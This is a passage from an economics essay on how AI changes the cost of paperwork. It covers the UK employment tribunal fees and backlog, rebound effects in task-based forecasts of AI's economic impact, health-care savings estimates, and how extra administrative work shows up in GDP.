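| Automated reading at $10 per filing | Reader's cost | 2,000 | $100,000 |
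| Fixed payment | Reason to send more | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |
| Removing the step | Number | 0 | $0 |

The $50 fee works well because it equals the office's cost of handling a claim. People then file only if a claim is worth at least $90 to them, which is its total cost to filer and office combined. The $54,000 the office collects is a transfer from filers, so it doesn't add to total costs. But the calculation ignores people who have a good claim and can't afford $50. The Financial Ombudsman Service's charge probably deterred some valid complaints too.

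A cap on total filings turns away those above the limit, regardless of merit. An equal limit per person is fairer and curbs the heaviest users, but the total can still grow as new people start filing. This is probably why arXiv's submissions reached a record after its per-person limit took effect. Length limits directly reduce the time needed to read each filing, but they suit simple disputes better than complicated ones.

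The common standard saves little because senders file more when filing is cheaper, which offsets most of the savings. Standards may save more when they cover the substance of a decision as well as the format of a message, as the shared contract terms in German and Dutch medical billing do.

A fixed payment removes the reason to escalate. In the bowel surgery example, the insurer could pay $21,500 for every operation, the average cost of a simple and a complex case. Hospitals would gain nothing by finding mild anaemia. But they would lose $3,500 on each complex patient, which would give them a reason to avoid the sickest people.

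Removing an administrative step is the only sure way to end its paperwork, and it makes sense when the step achieves little. But some steps hold down spending, as Brot and colleagues found for drug authorization, and removing them can cost far more than it saves in paperwork.

### What happened when British tribunals charged a fee

Britain's employment tribunals decide disputes between workers and employers, such as claims for unpaid wages or unfair dismissal. They were free to use until July 2013, when the government began charging £390 to take a simple claim to a hearing and £1,200 for a more complex one, with reductions for some people on low incomes.

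Employment tribunal claims by individuals fell by 66 percent in the first year of fees, from 53,844 to 18,480, and stayed down in the second, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017). The ministry estimated that an improving economy would have reduced them by only about 8 percent. The requirement that workers try conciliation first can't explain the initial drop, because it took effect in May 2014, and individual claims in the last three months of 2013 were already 64 percent lower than a year earlier.

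The government had predicted at least 31,863 individual claims a year, nearly twice as many as arrived in 2014–15, according to Adams and Prassl's *Vexatious Claims*.

Ministers hoped the fees would discourage weak claims in particular, but there is no good evidence that they did. About 16 percent of claims succeeded just before the fees began and about 13 percent two years later, and most of the rest were settled or withdrawn. If the fees had mainly removed weak claims, the share that succeeded should have risen. The comparison is imperfect, because the share that failed was already growing and tribunals had to dismiss claims when workers didn't pay the hearing fee. But the government accepted in court that it had no basis for saying that only stronger cases remained.

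Adams and Prassl argue that the fee deterred claims of low value rather than low merit. A break-even calculation supports this. Suppose half of the workers who win receive the full award and get their fees back, and the other half receive nothing. This is slightly harsher than the results of a government survey, in which 49 percent of winners eventually received everything and 16 percent received part. A worker owed £600 in wages, about the median award by Adams and Prassl's calculation, would need a 79 percent chance of winning to break even on the £390 fee. Someone claiming £10,000 for unfair dismissal would need only a 21 percent chance, despite paying a fee three times as high.

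The claims changed as predicted. Complaints in the cheaper category fell by 69 percent in the first year, and those in the more expensive category fell by 61 percent. The share of successful race discrimination claims with awards below £3,000 fell from 34 to 8 percent.

The tribunals' own costs fell much less than the number of claims. Spending fell 12 percent, from about £75 million in the year before the fees to £66 million in 2015–16. The tribunals saved roughly £225 for each case that disappeared, although the average case had cost about £1,250. Spending on judges' salaries and buildings doesn't fall as soon as claims do, so the filing example, in which the office saves its full $50 on every filing it avoids, overstates the saving in the first few years. Employers presumably saved legal costs as well. *Employment tribunal fees effective in saving unnecessary costs*, from the IEA, a free-market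 think tank, maintains that many of the earlier claims were weak and expensive to defend, but nobody seems to have measured that saving.

The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the fees in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), holding that they were unlawful from the start because they effectively prevented access to justice. People on low and middle incomes could pay only by giving up an acceptable standard of living. Even an affordable fee could block access if it made a small claim not worth pursuing, as it does for the worker owed £600. The government had not shown that less intrusive fees would fail, and the higher charge for complex claims indirectly discriminated against women, who brought more of them.

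The court also rejected the government's assumption that a claim benefits only the people involved. Decisions clarify the law for everyone, and employers who know that workers can sue have a reason to obey it. Therefore a fee equal to the reader's cost, which looks ideal in the filing example, would be too high wherever claims have this wider value. The court did not rule out fees, and it pointed to the ordinary county courts, where fees for small claims started at £50 and rose with the amount in dispute.

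Claims more than doubled in the year after the ruling, according to Oxford Department of Economics' *A Journey to Justice*.

### The tribunals' backlog today

The tribunals are still free to use, and they can't keep up with new claims. They received 14,000 individual claims between April and June 2026, 28 percent more than a year earlier, but completed only 6,100, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). At that rate, the 70,000 open claims would take nearly three years to clear even if no more arrived.

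AI's part in this is uncertain. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports judges' warnings that AI is increasing the volume and complexity of submissions, but EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) says that judges call the evidence on complexity anecdotal. The number of claims is not unusual. Harris's *Employment Tribunal Backlog Continues to Grow* reports that tribunals received 50,000 individual claims in 2025–26, fewer than in the year before fees were introduced and far fewer than the 71,000 in 2009–10. They completed only 26,000. Later figures will be an even poorer guide to AI's effect because, as Young's *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (2026) explains, workers have had six months instead of three to bring most claims since October 2026.

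The government has ruled out bringing back fees, after reports that ministers were considering a flat charge of £55. HR Grapevine's *'A basic right'* (2025) describes the reaction from trade unions. On the same assumptions as before, the worker owed £600 would need only a 17 percent chance of winning to justify paying £55. A fee this small would deter far fewer good claims, but it probably wouldn't deter many bad ones either. The tribunals have instead issued guidance stressing how hard it is to obtain interim relief, an order that can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll until the hearing, according to Dino's *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (2026).

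A fee would be even harder to defend for benefit appeals, which rose by 55 percent in the year to April–June 2026. Claimants won 60 percent of the appeals that reached a hearing, the same share as a year earlier. The newest appeals could be weaker, but the tribunal has yet to decide most of them because the average appeal takes 37 weeks.

### If AI reads as cheaply as it writes

Most of the argument so far depends on paperwork being expensive to read, and AI is making that cheap. If software can check a filing for as little as it costs to write one, extra volume may hardly matter. This objection seems right for much routine paperwork.

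Suppose AI cuts the sender's cost in the filing example by 96 percent, from $100 to $4, and can cut the reading cost by the same proportion, from $50 to $2. If senders respond to cost as before, filings rise to about 11,400.

| | Filings | Senders spend | Office spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| AI writes, people read | 11,400 | $45,600 | $570,000 | $615,600 |
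| AI writes and reads | 11,400 | $45,600 | $22,800 | $68,400 |
| AI writes and reads, people also check one in five | 11,400 | $45,600 | $136,800 | $182,400 |

When both costs fall by the same proportion, total cost rises only if the price elasticity is above 1. The elasticity here is about 0.76, so total cost falls by more than half even though the office receives eleven times as many filings. An elevenfold increase is unlikely, because most procedures would run out of people with something to claim. Making filings cheaper to read would therefore preserve the saving in many offices where applicants don't compete.

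In the last row, the total cost exceeds its old level once people have to check more than about one filing in seven, because there are many more filings and human time is as expensive as before.

#### Why rivals may keep spending

Cheaper reading saves less in a dispute. In the $10,000 lawsuit, the two sides spend $5,000 between them whatever a page costs. If AI made the judge's reading free, the whole dispute would cost $5,000, compared with $6,000 before either side had AI, and the $1,000 saving would come entirely from the judge's work. If extra pages stopped making any difference, the parties might spend the money on expert witnesses or a more capable AI model instead.

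Competitions with many entrants could use up even more of the saving. In the contest model, 100 equal applicants for a $10,000 grant would together spend $9,900 on their proposals, nearly the full value of the prize. Panels have a reason to restrict entry because scientists can read only so many proposals, but they have much less reason to if they read with AI. If entering also takes almost no work, more people will apply.

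AI readers could also reduce the spending if they were harder to sway with polish. If an AI found the relevant facts in a short, plain proposal as reliably as in a polished one, applicants would have less reason to polish. It is unclear whether AI readers will judge this way, and applicants will be able to test their proposals on the same kind of software before sending them.

#### Where a person still decides

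The share of documents that people must check differs widely between procedures. Where the law requires a medical professional to review only denials, a person would need to check about one request in 13 at Medicare Advantage's 2024 denial rate, so much of the saving from automated reading could survive. In court, a judge is responsible for every ruling, even if software summarises the filings. British tribunals dealt with 65 percent of benefit appeals at a hearing in April to June 2026.

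Elsewhere, as in arXiv's moderation, using human judgement is a choice. Governments and organisations could rely on it less as AI improves, and they should probably consider doing so for small, routine disputes.

Even then, people who lost would probably want the right to appeal to a person. Suppose AI decides 10,000 small claims and rejects half. If one in ten rejected claimants appeals, a judge has 500 cases to hear, but if a chatbot makes it so easy to appeal that half do, the judge has 2,500.

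## What this means for forecasts of AI's economic effect

Economists often forecast AI's effect on the economy by estimating which tasks, such as drafting a letter or checking a form, AI will make cheaper and by how much. They then add up the savings. This works well if people keep doing about as much of each task as before. In administrative work, however, people often do more of a task once it becomes cheaper, and the usual calculations don't account for that increase.

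### How a task-based forecast works

The economist Daron Acemoglu has made the best-known cautious forecast. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saved on each. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, uses these values for the United States over ten years:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of work, by value, that AI could help with | 20% |
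| Part of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Share of work affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Labour cost saved on each affected task | 27% |
| Total cost saved on each affected task | 14.4% |
| Gain in productivity after ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

Labour makes up only a little over half of the total cost, so the total falls by a smaller percentage than the labour cost does. The 27 percent is the average from two experiments. In one, professionals who used ChatGPT to write documents such as short reports and emails took 40 percent less time. In the other, customer support workers with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive.

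MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts American productivity growth since 1947 at about 2 percent a year, so the gain Acemoglu forecasts from AI over ten years equals about four months of growth at that rate. Acemoglu lowers his forecast to about 0.53 percent because the experiments tested fairly easy tasks, and AI may save less on tasks that depend heavily on context.

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs were far more optimistic. They expected AI to add nearly 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in American output per worker, or about 16 percent over ten years. They assumed that AI could automate about a quarter of current work, that most companies would adopt it, and that most displaced workers would find other jobs.

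Much of the disagreement is about the inputs to Acemoglu's formula. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used other published values and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Modest inputs are enough for a gain of that size. If AI could help with 40 percent of work, 60 percent of that were worth automating and each task became 30 percent cheaper, the gain would be 7.2 percent. Higher values are much easier to defend today because Acemoglu's inputs come from tools that are now several generations old.

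Research from 2026 focuses more on whether the formula itself is right. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by the economist Charles Jones on "weak links", the steps in a process that AI doesn't speed up and that hold back everything else. This work assumes that some essential tasks stay slow for a long time. The paper also describes a growth model that includes such bottlenecks but allows AI to reach them quickly. In that model, growth can accelerate without limit, provided that automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

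### Forecasts for American health care

*The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (Sahni, Stein and colleagues, 2023) estimates that wider use of AI could save 5 to 10 percent of American health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. The estimate adds up savings from specific uses of AI and assumes that hospitals, doctors and insurers adopt 2023 technology within five years, without reducing quality or access to care. Like RAND's 2005 forecast for electronic records, it describes what could happen if adoption goes well. The book version lists Sahni as a partner at McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises health companies.

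The group returned to the subject in August 2026 with *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending* (Sahni, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2026). A September article in the medical journal *JAMA*, also led by Sahni, makes AI the largest part of a plan to hold health spending below 20 percent of GDP in 2034, which would require spending $242 billion less than currently projected. According to *A critical look at what initiatives can control US health care spending* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), AI accounts for more than 60 percent of the largest saving the article considers possible. Paying hospitals the same rates as cheaper clinics for the same outpatient services accounts for another 22 percent.

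Levin-Scherz, a doctor who writes about employers' health plans, doubts that AI will lower health costs. Providers are using AI to justify higher bills, and hospitals and insurers may keep what they save on administration instead of lowering prices. In that case, AI would still save labour, but employers and patients wouldn't benefit.

Other researchers expect AI to raise health spending. In *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, which they call a thought exercise, Kocher, Zhao and Duffy consider this the more likely result in the short to medium term because most American doctors and hospitals are still paid for each service and face little competition. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, according to *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026). The institute's director, Caroline Pearson, points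 out that administrative tools have spread fastest because they are unregulated and earn money for whoever adopts them.

Health companies' AI purchases support Pearson's point. Menlo Ventures, which invests in health technology, estimates that the industry spent $1.4 billion on AI in 2025 (Roy and S K, Reuters, March 2026). Hospital systems accounted for about $1 billion of this and insurers for only about $50 million. Since hospitals send the bills, much of their spending probably went to tools that raise payments as well as save work.

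These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Sahni and colleagues estimate what AI could save, while Kocher and colleagues predict how the industry will use it under current incentives. Different incentives could bring actual savings closer to the potential savings. Rediger argues that AI could make it much cheaper to measure patients' outcomes by extracting them from doctors' notes. Insurers could then pay for outcomes instead of for each service, which would give doctors and hospitals less reason to bill for more.

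David Cutler, who worked on the 2023 forecast, said in Tradeoffs' *The U.S. Saved $1 Trillion on Health Care* (2026) that AI could make the health bureaucracy more efficient, but that expecting the good scenario was partly "wishful thinking." The economist Hannah Neprash said at a March panel, covered in AJMC's *Experts Weigh Cost-Saving Promises of AI in Health Care* (2026), that nobody yet knows how AI will affect the health system's total spending.

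Even afterwards, it may be hard to tell whether AI saved money. Cutler and Klarnet (2026), in *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?*, found that medical spending in 2024, as a share of GDP, was 15 percent below forecasts made in 2010. The gap was nearly $1 trillion that year, several times what Sahni and colleagues expect AI to save. If ordinary forecasts can be that far off, total health spending could rise or fall regardless of how much AI had saved.

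### Correcting a forecast for rebound

The writing experiment behind Acemoglu's forecast measured how long it took to produce a document, but not how many more documents people would send once writing became easier, or how long others would spend reading them. A forecast that multiplies the saving on each task by today's amount of work assumes that the number of documents and the time spent reading them stay the same.

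Suppose administration makes up 20 percent of a sector's costs, the middle of the 15 to 25 percent range that AJMC gives for American health care. If AI cuts the cost of half of this work by 40 percent, the forecast saving is 20% × 50% × 40%, or 4 percent of the sector's costs. With a rebound of 75 percent, three quarters of that saving pays for additional administrative work, and the sector's costs fall by only 1 percent.

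The same correction can apply to part of a forecast. If half of the $200 billion to $360 billion in health savings came from administration, and that half had a 75 percent rebound, total savings would fall to between $125 billion and $225 billion. The 75 percent is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the rebound across a whole sector, and it would be much lower in work like processing tax returns.

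However, this correction treats all the additional work as worthless, which goes too far. If a sector spends 3 percent of its costs on extra claims and appeals, some of them will get people treatment or money they were owed. The true gain therefore also depends on how much each dollar of extra work is worth:

| Rebound | Extra work is worthless | Worth half its cost | Worth its full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
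| None | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4% |
| 75% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 150% | −2% | 1% | 4% |

In the last column, the rebound makes no difference. The sector spends more than forecast but gets something of equal value in return. Task-based forecasts rely on this reasoning, which economists call Hulten's theorem. In a well-functioning market, people buy more of something only if it is worth at least what it costs, so a forecast that ignores a rise in volume loses little accuracy and may even understate the gain.

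The reasoning fails when the person who decides to do more doesn't pay the full cost. In the filing example with 1,500 filings, the 500 new ones cost $90 each, counting the office's time, but are worth only $40 to $100 to their senders. If those values are spread evenly, they average $70, so the new filings lose an average of $20 each, or $10,000 in total. The original 1,000 senders save $60,000, which leaves a net gain of $50,000.

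The forecast saving was $60,000, and the simple correction for a 75 percent rebound cuts it to $15,000. The $50,000 is much closer to the forecast. But the simple correction can be about right in an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many pages and their chances of winning stay the same, the extra pages are worth little unless they help the judge reach a better decision.

Correcting a forecast therefore requires estimating the size of the rebound and the value of the extra work. The value is much harder to estimate. It is probably high for benefit claims from people who qualify and low for the fiftieth polished application to the same job.

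### More code, but few more products

Software development provides the best measurements so far of how much of a saving on one task reaches the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It used records of when developers used AI to compare those who took up each kind of tool with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 percent. The cumulative increase reached 140 percent with coding agents that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

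The gains shrank at each later step. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI started 50 percent more projects than those without it but published only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that people can use. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

A task-based forecast depends heavily on which measure of output it uses. If a developer makes 180 percent more commits and publishes 30 percent more releases in the same working time, the time per commit falls by 64 percent but the time per release falls by only 23 percent. A forecast that applied the commit figure to software as a whole would overstate the saving by a factor of almost three.

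Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. A simplified version of such a model shows the effect. Let *c* be the amount of code and *h* the human work that a release also needs, both starting at 1 and equally important. Output is then

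(½ · c⁻³ + ½ · h⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI raises *c* to 2.8 and *h* stays at 1, output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent. For larger gains, AI also has to take over some of the human work or make it faster.

Bottlenecks are a different problem from rebound, and a forecast for administrative work may need to allow for both. An insurer that drafts its decisions twice as fast will not issue twice as many if a doctor must approve each one, and the faster drafting may also lead to more appeals.

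The figures on app use suggest that even the number of releases overstates the benefit. People have a limited amount of time for apps, so a new one may mostly take users from others, much as one job applicant displaces another. But people may prefer the new app, a benefit that total use wouldn't measure. The developers' newest tools have also been available only briefly, and some of the extra code may lead to releases later.

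### How extra paperwork appears in GDP

Most forecasts of AI's economic effect are about GDP, which can rise because of paperwork that benefits nobody. GDP is the sum of household and government spending on goods and services, business investment, and exports minus imports. It doesn't separately count a company's everyday expenses, such as legal advice, because the price of what the company sells already covers them.

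Suppose the $10,000 lawsuit is between two neighbours, whose lawyers write twice as many pages with AI for the same fee. Household spending on lawyers is still $5,000. But to measure real output, statisticians have to adjust for changes in price. If they treat a page as the product, its price has halved and the output of legal services has doubled, but if they treat a whole lawsuit as the product, neither has changed.

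National accounts usually value government services at what they cost to provide, so another $1,000 spent on the judge's reading also adds $1,000 to measured government output. For certain services, some countries instead count the cases or claims handled. By that method, an office can appear more productive because it handles many more hopeless claims.

If the dispute were between two companies, their legal bills would not add directly to GDP. Lawyers would work on the dispute instead of something people want to buy, so measured productivity would fall. The same paperwork can therefore raise GDP, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on who pays for it. If everyone already has a job, extra work for courts and lawyers also takes workers away from other work, so GDP might barely change even though people get fewer useful goods and services.

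Hospital billing can distort the figures in a similar way. When a coding tool moves the bowel surgery patient into a higher-paying group, the insurer pays $7,000 more. If statisticians track the price of each payment group separately, they would see no price increase and would record the extra $7,000 as additional medical care, although the patient received the same operation.

GDP also misses some real savings because it leaves out unpaid time, such as the hours people spend on their own tax returns, benefit claims or lawsuits. If a chatbot saves a self-represented plaintiff two weeks of unpaid work, the saving does not appear in GDP, but the court's extra spending does if the plaintiff would not otherwise have sued.

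Acemoglu raises the related problem that AI may create new tasks with negative social value, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. Companies earn money from these tasks, so the tasks add to GDP while making people worse off. In Acemoglu's illustrative calculation, they could raise GDP by about 2 percent and lower welfare by about 0.7 percent. The calculation draws on a study of social media in which many students would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to leave a platform, but did not want to leave while others stayed.

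The two sides in the lawsuit face the same kind of trap when they buy AI tools. But Acemoglu's calculation covers new tasks, while most of the extra paperwork comes from people doing familiar tasks more often. The main forecast of 0.66 percent includes no deduction for either the new tasks or the extra paperwork.

### Company savings and system savings

UnitedHealth Group expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and HCA Healthcare expects to save about $400 million. Roy and S K report that the insurer Humana also expects AI to save it more than $100 million over a few years. Adding up these targets would not give the saving for the health system, even if they are all accurate.

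Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer and a hospital each spend $10 million a year on AI that saves them $15 million each in staff time. The insurer also uses its AI to find reasons to refuse $60 million in payments, which the hospital then uses its own AI to win back.

| | Insurer | Hospital | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | $15 million | $15 million | $30 million |
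| Payments avoided or won | $60 million | $60 million | $0 |
| Cost of the tools | −$10 million | −$10 million | −$20 million |
| Net gain | $65 million | $65 million | $10 million |

Each company can truthfully report a gain of $65 million, because it would lose that much if it gave up its tool while the other company kept its own. Together they report $130 million, but the system saves only $10 million. If the two tools create more than $5 million of extra work for each side, the system saves nothing.

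The announcements that Roy and S K report do not separate saved labour from money gained at another company's expense. HCA's finance chief had earlier described its AI tools as a response to insurers' growing denials and underpayments, which suggests that at least part of HCA's gain comes at insurers' expense. The cost of the tools matters too. UnitedHealth hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026, more than it expects to save that year, and to invest at least as much in 2027. Some of this money is for helping patients find better care, and the investment may pay off later.

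Company targets also help check the larger forecasts. Roy and S K cite a McKinsey estimate that AI could save insurers $970 million for every $10 billion in revenue. UnitedHealth's insurance business had revenue of roughly $300 billion in 2024, so the estimate implies savings of about $29 billion a year. The whole company's target for 2026 is less than a thirtieth of that. The target and the estimate could both be right, because the target covers one early year and McKinsey describes potential savings. But savings would have to grow far beyond that target to reach McKinsey's figure, and part of the figure comes from managing claims and prior authorization, where an insurer can save money at a hospital's expense.

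### When other gains are much larger

Someone who expects AI to transform science could accept all of this and still consider it unimportant, because a forecast that counts only savings on existing tasks leaves out discoveries. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu's forecast would be considerably higher if AI affected a larger share of tasks or made discoveries such as new materials and drugs.

A rough comparison supports this view. Health care is about 18 percent of American GDP, so a 4 percent saving there would be worth 0.72 percent of GDP. If a rebound used up 75 percent of that saving on worthless extra work, 0.18 percent would remain, a loss of 0.54 percent of GDP. If faster research raised productivity growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year, the economy would be about 5 percent larger after ten years than otherwise, a gain more than nine times the loss. If AI doubled productivity growth to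 4 percent, the economy would be about 21 percent larger.

On this scale, wasted paperwork in health care would not come close to cancelling the gains from AI. Such waste could still determine whether a hospital, court or benefit office saves money, which is usually what administrators buying these tools want to know. Better medicine can also raise health spending. Levin-Scherz expects AI to speed up the approval of expensive new drugs, and AJMC reports Neprash's warning that AI may find more minor abnormalities, leading to more tests and procedures. Spending more on a drug that cures people may be an excellent use of money, unlike paying more for the same operation with no added benefit.

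Research also depends on administration. Suppose a project spends 9 months waiting for a grant decision and then takes 15 months of work. If AI cuts the work to 1 month, the project finishes in 10 months instead of 24. But if proposals also become easier to write, and the grant agency receives so many that its decision takes 15 months, the project takes 16 months, more than 90 percent of which is waiting. The agency could let AI decide which projects to fund, or researchers could become so productive that most projects need no grant. Either change would remove the bottleneck. Forecasts of very fast growth assume that similar bottlenecks are removed across most of the economy.
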